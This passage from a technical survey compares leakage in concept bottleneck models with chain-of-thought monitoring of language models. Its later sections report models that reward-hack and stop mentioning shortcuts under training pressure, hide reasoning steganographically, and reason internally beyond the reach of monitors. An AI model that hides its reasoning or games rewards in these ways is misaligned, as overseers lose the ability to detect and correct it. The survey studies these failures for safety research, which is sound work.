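The argument assumes that real concept lists are usually incomplete and that people won't accept a large loss of accuracy for a more interpretable model. Espinosa Zarlenga cites user studies for the second assumption. If both hold, the label predictor must receive the I(Y;X|C) bits that the list leaves out, which no clean version of the concepts could contain. The argument also assumes that a model can receive this information and still respond well when someone corrects its concepts.

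The first premise is hard to dispute, and the need for outside information follows from the definition of an incomplete list. Whether the premise about accuracy holds depends on how the model is used. A birdwatcher would probably choose the more accurate app, but a hospital that must justify each diagnosis might prefer a weaker model that it can check. The premise about corrections is empirical, and most of the later dispute is about it.

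Espinosa Zarlenga uses "leakage" more broadly than most of the work described so far, and includes side channels. The definition of interconcept leakage is also slightly different. It compares a score with the true value of another concept:

I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ), for two different concepts i and j.

The second index is essential because the inequality could never hold if j were equal to i. A score can't contain more information about a concept than the concept's own value does: I(Ĉᵢ;Cᵢ) ≤ H(Cᵢ) = I(Cᵢ;Cᵢ).

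*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a middle position, treating extra information about the answer as useful if the designer controls it well, but extra information about other concepts as always undesirable. For example, a change in pixel brightness might leave "red" true of an object but change whether it is "edible", and the score for "red" should not reflect the change in edibility. This distinction is sensible but may be hard to maintain in practice, because information about another relevant concept is often information about the answer too.

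### Sufficiency and localisation

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Both assume that each concept's representation, Ĉᵢ, consists of a concept part, C̄ᵢ, and a residual part, Rᵢ. A user who corrects the concept overwrites C̄ᵢ and leaves Rᵢ unchanged. R is all the residual parts together, and the subscript −i means "every concept except i".

- Sufficiency: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). The residual contains everything about the answer that the image reveals and the true concepts don't.
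- Localisation: I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ). The concept part tells the label predictor as much that it couldn't get elsewhere as the true concept would.

In the example with four bird species, "black wings" gives one bit about the species and leaves out another. Suppose the model passes on a clean yes or no for wings, plus one unlabelled unit. Both conditions then require a value of one bit:

| What the unlabelled unit contains | Sufficiency: I(Y;R\|C) | Localisation: I(Y;C̄\|R) | Benign? |
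|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 1 bit | No |
| Whether the bird is A or C, rather than B or D | 1 bit | 1 bit | Yes |
| The species itself | 1 bit | 0 bits | No |

If the unit contains the species itself, the label predictor can ignore the wings, and correcting them may change nothing. If the unit contains only the missing bit, the predictor also needs the wings, so correcting them can change the answer from C to A.

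An ordinary soft CBM with missing concepts can't meet these conditions. Correcting a concept overwrites its whole score, including the decimals that hold the extra information, so no residual remains. Benign leakage therefore needs a design in which some extra information survives correction, such as a concept embedding model or a side channel.

The conditions also allow the concept part to carry information unrelated to the concept. Suppose the wing score identifies all four species through its decimals, while the unlabelled unit also separates A and C from B and D. Sufficiency still holds. Localisation holds too, because someone who knows the unit's value learns exactly one more bit from the score. The leak would count as benign even though the wing score contains a full bit that has nothing to do with whether the wings are black. The informal description of benign leakage would probably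 exclude this case, because it describes the residual as orthogonal to the concept part, but neither formula excludes it.

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) sets a stricter standard. It treats leakage as a failure to separate what a concept refers to from everything else in the image, and argues that a concept aligned with its human meaning has no leakage at all. The wing score in this example would not meet that standard.

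### Training with every concept corrected

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a third term to the usual concept and task losses:

L_int = E[ L_Y( f(g(x | C := c)), y ) ].

The notation C := c means that the true concept values have replaced the predicted ones. In training, the encoder first processes an image as usual. The training code then corrects every concept, leaves the residual unchanged, runs the label predictor again and measures the error in the new answer. A weight, λ_int, sets how much this error counts in the training loss. The procedure takes only one extra pass through the label predictor, and it added about 10% to the training time of a concept embedding model.

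A short proof connects this loss with sufficiency. If the label predictor is flexible enough to learn the true probabilities, the lowest loss it can reach after correction is

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C).

The data fix the first term, so the encoder can lower the loss only by raising the quantity in the sufficiency condition, I(Y;R|C), which is the information about Y that the residual R adds to the true concepts C.

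The proof assumes that corrections affect only the concept part, and it doesn't show that training will produce localisation. In the four-species table, a unit that contains the missing bit and a unit that contains the whole species allow the same minimum loss. Espinosa Zarlenga expects training to prefer the unit with only the missing bit, because neural networks tend to learn simpler solutions first. When the true concepts are already available, using them and encoding only what is missing should be simpler than encoding the concepts again elsewhere.

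An experiment with an opaque network gives this idea some support. Espinosa Zarlenga assigned 22 bird concepts to 22 units in the network's second-to-last layer and trained it with L_int, but without a concept loss. The network learned to respond to corrections, and the chosen units predicted their concepts with an average AUC of 80.79%, even though they weren't trained to match the concept labels. This shows only that each unit contained information about its concept. Localisation also requires that the same information isn't available to the label predictor elsewhere.

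### A leaky model that looks like a clean one

The main experiment uses the bird photographs with only 22 concepts, drawn from a random quarter of the attribute groups. Several leaky designs still responded well to corrections, including concept embedding models trained with random corrections. Others hardly improved, including jointly trained logit models and concept embedding models trained without random corrections. When Espinosa Zarlenga repeated the test with all 112 concepts, every leaky design improved with corrections, though some only slightly. So leakage doesn't always make corrections useless, but it is more likely to when concepts are missing.

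Adding L_int made the unresponsive designs respond. The most extreme was a hybrid CBM, which has unlabelled units beside its concept scores. It had 500 of them, against 22 concepts, so it had plenty of room to bypass the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga compared it with an independently trained soft CBM, which leaks very little:

| Measure | Hybrid CBM with L_int | Independent CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.31% | 47.61% |
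| Average concept AUC | 93.65% | 93.90% |
| Top-five weights shared with an independent CBM | 4.31 | 4.45 (between two runs) |

The last row compares the linear label predictors. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model and counted how many appeared on both lists. On average, the hybrid shared 4.31 of its five with the independent model, almost as many as two independent models that differed only in their random starting point shared with each other. Without L_int, the hybrid shared 2.01. Five inputs picked at random from the hybrid's 522 would include, on average, about 0.05 of the independent model's five. The similarity also held for lists of other lengths.

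Espinosa Zarlenga asks why people who consider the independent model interpretable shouldn't say the same of the hybrid. The weights show that the hybrid uses its concepts much as the independent model does. This is expected because L_int trains the hybrid's label predictor on true concept values, as independent training does.

But the comparison is weak evidence about what the 500 unlabelled units do because, as in other side channels, a small weight can have a large effect. The accuracy figures are better evidence. The hybrid's accuracy was about 25.7 percentage points higher, so the two models must have given different answers for at least a quarter of the birds. The hybrid was also more accurate after several corrections than the independent model was after all of them, so its advantage can't come from detecting the 22 concepts better. The sidechannel independence score would directly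 measure how many of the hybrid's answers depend on the unlabelled units.

The response to corrections also held on four more tasks, which used all 312 bird attributes, everyday objects with 143 automatically labelled concepts, animals with 9 of 85 concepts, and 717 kinds of scene with about 20 images each. On the scenes, Espinosa Zarlenga also trained versions that switched off 75% of the unlabelled units at random during training, to keep them from memorising individual images. On the animals, L_int made a jointly trained soft CBM more accurate than an independent one before any corrections, but the joint model's accuracy fell as corrections began. That fits the definition, since correcting an ordinary score destroys the information that leaked into it.

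### When a correct correction makes things worse

The most direct challenge came in October 2026 from a group that includes Espinosa Zarlenga and one of the researchers who worked with Parisini on measuring leakage. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, define intervention harm as the increase in a model's average task loss when someone replaces predicted concepts with their true values. For a set S of corrected concepts, the harm is

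η(S) = (average loss after correcting S) − (average loss with no corrections).

They prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency comes arbitrarily close to holding.

Their proof uses a small model with one known concept C and one hidden factor U, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The answer is Y = C + bU, where b is greater than 1. The encoder gets the concept wrong with a small probability p. The residual Z is 0 if the hidden factor equals the *predicted* concept and 1 otherwise. The label predictor recovers the hidden factor by comparing Z with the concept score, then computes the answer.

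Suppose b is 10 and C and U are both 1, so the right answer is 11. If the encoder wrongly predicts that C is 0, then Z is 1 because U differs from the prediction. The label predictor decodes U as 1 and outputs 0 + 10 = 10, which is off by 1. Now a user corrects the concept to 1. Z is still 1, which still indicates that U differs from the concept value, so the label predictor decodes U as 0. It outputs 1 + 0 = 1, which is off by 10.

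The correction was right, but the residual was only meaningful alongside the original mistake. The average squared error rises from p to b²p, so the harm is (b² − 1)p. With p = 0.01 and b = 10, the error rises from 0.01 to 1. The residual still supplies about 0.92 of the one bit that the concept leaves out, so sufficiency nearly holds. As p shrinks, sufficiency comes closer to holding exactly, and increasing b increases the harm without limit.

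The harm can be unlimited only if the answer is a number that can be wrong by any amount. The model in the proof is wrong with probability p both before and after the correction, so the correction changes only the size of its errors. In a classifier that receives yes-or-no concepts, a correction changes nothing for images whose concepts were already right, so accuracy can't fall by more than the share of images with a concept error.

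Espinosa Zarlenga had already acknowledged that benign leakage doesn't guarantee useful corrections, because their effect also depends on how the label predictor behaves. A hybrid CBM trained in the ordinary way may keep its concepts separate from its extra information and still respond badly to corrections. The theorem shows how badly it can respond, even with the best possible label predictor for uncorrected inputs. The two conditions describe what information the representation contains, but not what the label predictor will do with a combination of concepts and residual that it never receives in normal use.

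### Correcting some concepts but not others

L_int trains the label predictor on corrected inputs, but only with all the concepts corrected at once. Real users will usually check only a few. With 50 concepts there are 2⁵⁰ possible sets of corrections, about a quadrillion, and L_int directly trains the model on just one of them.

A partial correction can produce a combination of concept values that makes no sense. Suppose an encoder mistakes brown wings for black ones. If the user sets "brown wings" to yes but leaves "black wings" at 0.9, the label predictor receives values describing a bird whose wings are both colours. The residual may also remain consistent with black wings.

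Verghese and colleagues therefore add a monotonic loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the answer worse:

L_mono = E[ max(0, ℓ(S ∪ {i}) − ℓ(S)) ].

Here ℓ(S) is the task loss on one image with the concepts in S corrected, and i is the next concept to correct. During training, they correct a random number of concepts, correct one more, and compare the two losses. The penalty is zero unless the extra correction increases the loss. It updates only the residual and the label predictor, so training can't reduce the penalty by making the concept predictions less accurate.

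They first tested this on artificial data with five known concepts and 2 to 15 hidden ones. With only five concepts to correct, they could check all 120 orders of correction. Without either loss, 84% of the orders included a step where the result was worse than with no correction. L_int removed the average harm from correcting all the concepts, but not the harm from correcting only some of them. Adding L_mono cut the largest harm from partial correction by up to 99.7%.

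The bird-photograph experiment used 80 different lists of 50 attributes, with three hybrid CBMs trained on each list. Each model also had 32 unlabelled units. The attributes were then corrected one at a time, in 512 random orders. Without the extra training losses, L_int and L_mono, correcting all 50 attributes increased the average loss by 0.0198. With L_int, it reduced the loss by 0.0019, but in 91.2% of the orders the corrections were still harmful at some point. Adding L_mono lowered that share to 51.4%, and the average of the largest harms from partial correction fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout.

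These harms were common but very small, so "91.2% of paths" sounds much more alarming than it is. Verghese and colleagues counted any increase in average loss above 0.00000001 as harmful. In a typical case, an increase of 0.0054 means that the model's probability for the right species falls by about 0.5% of its value. But these are averages over all the test birds, so they could hide a few birds for which a correction made the prediction much worse.

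Some of the harm may also come from the test itself. Many of the attributes exclude one another, so correcting them one at a time in random order creates contradictions. Koh and colleagues avoided this by correcting whole groups together. Verghese and colleagues acknowledge that some of their partly corrected states are implausible and that real users would not choose concepts at random.

Harm also tended to be greater when the concept list left more about the species unexplained, which is the situation benign leakage is meant to address. The association was modest, with harm rising by 0.08 to 0.19 standard deviations for each standard deviation of incompleteness. L_int made the concept predictions somewhat less accurate, raising their mean squared error from 0.141 to 0.156, and L_mono recovered only part of the lost accuracy. In the earlier hybrid experiment, concept AUC had barely differed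 from the independent model's.

### Useful corrections and complete explanations

A person might still be unable to verify the model's answers even if training removed all intervention harm. A correction test measures whether the answer improves when the concepts are corrected, but verifying an answer means checking that it follows from the concepts. In the four-species example, a model with a benign leak passes the correction test because correcting the wings moves its answer to the right pair of species. The user still can't verify the answer, because nothing the model displays explains why it is A rather than B.

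Espinosa Zarlenga replies that models without leakage share this limitation, because they also explain only part of the task when concepts are missing. If both kinds of model offer partial explanations and respond to corrections, there seems to be little reason to choose the less accurate one.

This is a good argument about usefulness, but "partial explanation" could mean a partial explanation of the species or of the model's answer. If a model doesn't leak and answers A for every black-winged bird, the concept is a poor explanation of what makes a bird an A but a complete explanation of the model's answer, because anyone can recompute that answer from the concept. The leaky model uses more information about the species, but its concept explains less of its answer. It is the better choice for someone who wants the best guess, but the model without leakage is more useful to someone who has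 to establish why a model gave an answer, even if the reason turns out to be inadequate.

Espinosa Zarlenga also considers the claim that leakage makes models uninterpretable to be unfalsifiable, because its supporters rarely define interpretability in a measurable way. This criticism is fair for many broad claims in the field. But the claim that the displayed concepts determine the answer is narrower, and a reviewer can test it in a hybrid CBM by correcting every concept and replacing the unlabelled units with constants. A designer could also run this test on each new image and warn the user when the unlabelled units decided the answer. The test is possible because the extra information is in known units, which is an advantage over leakage through the decimals of the concept scores.

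Espinosa Zarlenga deliberately leaves safety out of the defence of leakage. Leaked information may stop corrections from working on unfamiliar images, as Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had found with noisy photographs. It may also help a model learn shortcuts, which are clues that work on the training data but have no proper connection with the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts these concerns as legitimate and does not try to refute them, on the grounds that shortcuts are a problem for neural networks in general.

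That is true, but one of the main reasons to inspect a model is to catch shortcuts, and the sufficiency condition does not exclude them. It requires the residual to contain whatever the image reveals about the answer beyond the concepts, whether from the bird or the background. In the experiment by Koh and colleagues that gave each species its own scenery, a hybrid CBM could use the wings to narrow the choice to A or B and the scenery to decide between them. Its leakage would still count as benign, and corrections would work well on test photographs with the same scenery.

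## Does the same problem arise when people monitor a model's written reasoning?

The same problem arises when people monitor a chain of thought, the text that a language model writes while working towards its answer. People read this text for much the same reason that a clinician reads the scores in a CBM, because it comes between the input and the answer and seems to show why the model gave that answer. But the text can carry information that its reader doesn't notice, and the answer can depend on information that never appears in the text.

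### How far the text is a bottleneck

In an ordinary CBM, ŷ = f(g(x)), so the input can affect the answer only through the concepts. A language model writes a text t in response to a question x, then gives an answer y with probability p(y|x,t). When it answers, it can still use the question and everything it has computed internally, so it resembles a CBM with a side channel, with the text in place of the concepts.

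On hard problems, the text is closer to a true bottleneck. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the structure of the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, information moves up through a fixed stack of layers and can't move back down. A result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes it into the text and reads it back. A long enough series of steps, each depending on the one before, must therefore pass through the text, which serves as the model's working memory.

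This ensures that the text contains information the model needs, but not that people can understand it. Models mostly write readable language because they learned from human writing. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has the same weakness, because its architecture forces information through the concepts, but training only encourages those concepts to keep their intended meanings.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish the need to reason in writing from the tendency to do so. If a model can't plan a complicated theft without notes, it has to write down some of the plan. A model that doesn't need notes may still write them, and a monitor (an automated system that reads the text and flags anything suspicious) can then catch the plan. But for such a model, a text with nothing suspicious in it is weak evidence of good behaviour, because the objectionable reasoning may have stayed in the activations,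 the internal numbers that the layers pass along.

Monitoring written reasoning has been useful in practice. Models that cheat or sabotage data often write that they are doing so, in phrases like "Let's hack". OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) showed that GPT-4o could read the reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger model, and detect when it cheated on programming tasks. Reading the reasoning could work far better than watching only what the model did.

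Korbak and colleagues also call the opportunity fragile. Much of the training of reasoning models uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good final answers and changes the text in whatever way raises the reward, whether or not people can still follow it. In CBM terms, the concept weight λ is zero, and only what the model learned earlier keeps the text readable. More of this training could make the text drift away from ordinary language. Rewarding the text for looking acceptable may make it a worse guide to how the model reaches its decisions. Because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, training the answer to please people can also change the reasoning indirectly. Some newer architectures reason in internal values between words and might not need the text at all.

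### Four ways a text can mislead

Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, separate four cases that people often confuse. Steganography means hiding information in a message that looks innocent to those who can't decode it. Suppose a model is choosing between two job applicants:

- Unfaithful reasoning: the model picks an applicant because of a familiar surname but writes only about work experience. The text is readable, but it doesn't give the real cause.
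- Encoded reasoning: the model compares the applicants in a private shorthand. The text may well contain the real cause, but nobody else can follow it, and this is obvious to any reader.
- Steganographic messaging: the model has already decided, and writes an ordinary assessment whose phrasing also tells a second model which applicant to favour.
- Steganographic reasoning: the text looks like an ordinary assessment, but its phrasing also records the steps of an unrelated calculation. The model reads each step back in order to work out the next one.

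Three of these have a rough counterpart in concept models. Unfaithful reasoning resembles the energy-based model that displayed clean concepts but predicted from the image. Encoded reasoning resembles a bottleneck with unlabelled units. Steganographic messaging is closest to leakage, because a person takes a score of 0.98 or 0.88 to mean "black wings", while the label predictor uses the exact value to identify a particular species. Steganographic reasoning has no counterpart in an ordinary CBM, which computes its scores once and never feeds them back in for further computation.

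The distinction matters for one of the main safety arguments about written reasoning. If a task is too hard for a model to do without writing, and the text contains no trace of that task, then the model probably isn't doing it. This argument still holds if the reasoning is unfaithful, because the necessary steps would have to appear somewhere in the text. It also holds for encoded reasoning, which would be visible as gibberish, and for hidden messages, which only pass on something the model already knows. Steganographic reasoning would defeat the argument, but Schulz and colleagues found that models learn it much less readily than hidden messages or encoded reasoning. Models can learn it in favourable conditions, though nobody has yet observed it in a production model.

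### What a text is worth to each reader

Under the classical definition of steganography, a perfect hidden message is statistically indistinguishable from innocent ones, and an inspector detects an imperfect one by finding where it deviates from them. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out that this doesn't work for a chain of thought, because collecting a sample of innocent reasoning requires already knowing which texts are innocent. Normal reasoning also varies a lot between models.

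Odd wording is a poor substitute for such a sample. OpenAI's GPT-5 reportedly used words like "marinade" in its reasoning for no clear reason, and training can produce odd wording without anything being hidden. Text with hidden content can also look normal.

Anwar and colleagues instead compare how much the text helps two readers. The Receiver can decode any hidden content. The Sentinel has similar abilities but doesn't know the code. Both attempt the same task, with and without the text. For the Receiver, the usable information in a text T is

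I_rec = U_rec(Y|X,T) − U_rec(Y|X),

where Y is the right answer, X is what both readers know already, and U_rec is the best average score that a reader of the Receiver's kind can achieve. I_sen is the same quantity for the Sentinel. The steganographic gap is the difference between them:

Δ = I_rec − I_sen.

Dividing Δ by I_rec gives the share of the text's usable information that only the Receiver can get at.

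Suppose both readers solve 40% of a set of programming problems on their own. With the text, the Receiver solves 90% and the Sentinel 60%. Then I_rec is 50 points, I_sen is 20 points and the gap is 30 points, so the Sentinel misses three-fifths of the benefit the Receiver gets from the text. People can detect this gap without finding the hidden code, because the code's effect shows in the Receiver's performance.

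The same calculation works for leakage. In the example with four bird species, the label predictor is the Receiver, and a person who reads only "black wings: yes" or "black wings: no" is the Sentinel. Both would get 25% accuracy by guessing. The scores raise the label predictor's accuracy by 75 points, to 100%, and the person's by 25 points, to 50%, so the gap is 50 points. In bits, the gap is 1, which is the same leaked bit that the concepts-task leakage score detects.

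Leakage measures require the true concepts, but the steganographic gap requires only a second reader, so it can apply to text. Neither depends on intent. A CBM leaks without intent, and a positive gap doesn't show that a model was trying to conceal anything. For example, reasoning written in French has a large gap for a Sentinel that reads only English, so the definition covers encoded reasoning as well as hidden messages. Anwar and colleagues use "steganographic reasoning" and "encoded reasoning" interchangeably, unlike Schulz and colleagues.

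The gap also depends on how good the Sentinel is at the task. A weaker Sentinel may get less from a plain text, and the gap will then look like hidden content. The formula assumes the best possible reader of each kind, but an experiment can only test particular readers. In controlled experiments, Anwar and colleagues found that the gap varied systematically with the strength of the encoding and the ability of the monitor, as it should.

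A text with a gap of zero can still contain hidden content, because the gap measures only content that helps with the chosen task. If the task is solving programming problems, a hidden message about which applicant to favour would not help either reader, so it would not affect the gap. The gap can also be zero when the reasoning is unfaithful, because a text that leaves out the real cause gives the Receiver nothing extra to decode.

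### A penalty that reached the reasoning

In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described how a training penalty for reward hacking had accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task properly. The accompanying safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026), estimated the effect from a small training run that was not part of any production model.

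During this run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that indicate hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A rough estimate shows how misleading the text had become. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the features that indicate them, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. A monitor that counted hacking terms would have shown the problem shrinking by more than half, when it had grown by about a quarter.

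The best evidence that the penalty caused this comes from a passage of the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In a comparable run after Google had hidden the model's thoughts, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. The comparison is good, but it involves only two small runs. The model may also have discussed some of the "silent" shortcuts in words that the analysis didn't recognise as being about hacking.

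Leakage puts extra information into the readable layer, whereas the penalty in this accident drove information out of it. In both cases, training reduced the measured quantity in the easiest way. Here, the model could avoid part of the penalty by not mentioning a shortcut, which was easier than giving up the reward for taking it. Tong and colleagues similarly found that their CBM became no fairer when they deleted the concepts that looked most biased and retrained it.

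OpenAI had deliberately applied the same kind of pressure. In *CoT Monitoring*, adding a monitor to the training reward made agents more capable and better behaved when the pressure was light. Under stronger pressure, the agents learned to obscure the reasoning that the monitor penalised.

### Comparing the remedies

Several remedies for leakage have counterparts for written reasoning. The closest counterpart to thresholding is rewording, in which another model rewrites each step before the first model continues from it. Just as thresholding turns both 0.98 and 0.88 into "yes", rewording removes information carried only by the choice of words. If the model's accuracy then falls, the original wording may have carried information beyond its plain meaning.

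However, there is no agreed line between a text's meaning and its wording like the 0.5 threshold for a concept score. A careless rewrite of a proof could drop a condition that the model legitimately needed, which would lower accuracy even though nothing was hidden. Rewording also can't remove information that depends on the meaning, just as thresholding can't remove information in a model's mistakes. Anwar and colleagues note that their gap can detect hidden content that survives rewording.

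One way to check a model's written reasoning is to give it to a second model that never trained with the first. This resembles independent training in a concept bottleneck model, where the label predictor learns from true concepts and so cannot learn a private code from the encoder. If the second model can reach the same answer from the text, the text contains enough to support that answer in a form that others can use. The second model should also try the problem without the text, since a strong model might have solved it anyway.

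In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can measure faithfulness directly because that would require fully interpreting the model's internal computation. They instead measure legibility, which is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning someone with the user's expertise would need to reach the same answer. Another language model grades both from 0 to 4. They use only hard problems that the model solved, because on an easy problem the text might be a justification the model added after reaching its answer.

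Five models from 2025 scored between 97% and 100% for legibility and between 95% and 99% for coverage. But some answers from GPT-OSS were "never mentioned or supported by the reasoning", and some of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning left out most of the calculations. The models must have done at least part of the work behind those answers outside the text.

These are good scores, but the grader judges whether the reasoning is sufficient, which doesn't prove that the model used it. Emmons and colleagues also warn that the test doesn't replace checking how a model behaves when it tries to evade monitoring. In a stricter arrangement, the separate reader would give the final answer using the text alone. The input could then affect the answer only through the text, as in an ordinary CBM, but the system would lose whatever accuracy came from the first model's activations.

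The side-channel test removes a concept model's unlabelled information and keeps its readable concepts, whereas removing a language model's chain of thought takes away the readable text and leaves the activations, which nobody can switch off without stopping the model. The same result therefore has opposite meanings in the two tests. If a concept model gives the same answers on 90% of images without its side channel, its answers depend mostly on its concepts, but if a language model gives the same answers to 90% of questions without its chain of thought, it rarely needed the text.

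A low rate of agreement is more encouraging, but it shows only that the model needed to write something, not whether it used the words in their ordinary sense or some private one. Changing a single step is more like an intervention. If a tester changes a bridge's stated capacity from 10 tonnes to 5, a model that relies on that step should change its advice about a 7-tonne lorry. Korbak and colleagues suggest such edits as one measure of whether the text matters, since text that has little effect on the answer may be written only for show.

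Designers can also train models for readable reasoning, as they train the minimal CBM for clean scores. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward a model when its chain of thought has high mutual information with its output. This method needs no labels or monitor, so it avoids the kind of training pressure that caused problems at Google. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them through training against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

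The minimal CBM penalises surplus information in a score, whereas this method rewards the text for containing information about the output. Mutual information doesn't depend on whether a person can read the text, so in principle a coded text could earn as much reward as a plain one. The improvement in monitors' predictions is therefore better evidence for the method than its objective is.

### Decoding reasoning from the activations

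Even if the text becomes unreadable, the activations may still be readable. Fang and Marks (2025) tested this in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*. They trained a model with 70 billion parameters to reason in ROT-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, but to give its final answers in English. They then tried to recover the reasoning without using their knowledge of the cipher.

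The main tool was the logit lens. A language model's final step turns the activations of its last layer into a prediction of the next token. The logit lens applies that step to an earlier layer, which shows the word those activations most resemble. Each test question needed two intermediate facts. To name the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, for example, the model had to identify Sally Ride and then California. Writing in cipher, it named the correct person 73.5% of the time and the correct state 83.7% of the time.

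In the middle-to-late layers, the lens often showed the English word the model was about to write in cipher. It worked best around layer 58. Fang and Marks joined these words, removed repetitions and had a small language model turn the result into readable paragraphs. A larger model then graded how closely the paragraphs matched the original reasoning. Reconstructions from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40, and keeping only the words the lens showed with high confidence improved them further.

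Saralajew and colleagues had similarly found information in a concept embedding model's hidden vectors that its displayed scores lacked. But they were looking for the species and had labels to train a classifier with, whereas Fang and Marks recovered whole passages without being told what to look for. Their method requires access to the model's activations, which people outside the company that runs a model usually don't have.

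The test was also favourable. Fang and Marks made their training data by converting the model's own English reasoning into cipher, so the model may have kept reasoning in English and encrypted each word in its last layers. They acknowledge this, and add that a code that arises through reinforcement learning might not correspond to English so neatly. The result shows that unreadable text doesn't always mean unreadable reasoning, but a test with such a simple cipher provides little evidence about harder codes.

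### Where the comparison fails

A CBM's concepts have labels, such as a record of whether each species of bird has black wings, so a researcher can subtract what the label reveals from what the score reveals. No annotator could supply the correct value for a sentence of written reasoning like "it looks easier to start with the second equation". Many different texts can lead properly to the same answer, and even when a step is clearly true or false, that doesn't show whether the model relied on it. Researchers therefore have no label to use in calculating the leakage scores, and a person who intervenes has no correct value to enter. Coverage and the steganographic gap avoid the need for labels by using a second reader, but their results then depend on how good that reader is.

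Written reasoning has one advantage: it isn't limited to a fixed list of concepts. A bird model with 22 concepts can't report a clue outside that list, so training can push it to encode the clue in another concept's score. A language model can name any clue it uses, so it need not have missing concepts, one of the main causes of leakage. It may still leave the clue out, however.

The more serious difference is that a language model also computes outside its text. The argument from working memory covers only tasks that are too long for the activations alone, and that limit is rising. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured it with mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing any steps. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier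 model had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study from OpenAI, Pachocki (2026) links the ability to reason without writing to general progress. Models that predict text better before any further training also reason better without writing, and so do models with certain changes to their architecture. Pachocki calls this ability an imperfect measure of how easily people can monitor a model, but expects monitoring through the text to become harder as models grow more intelligent. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports the same trend from tests of models before release. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening faster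 than they had anticipated. As models become able to do more tasks within their activations, there are fewer tasks for which clean written reasoning is good evidence that the model did nothing else.
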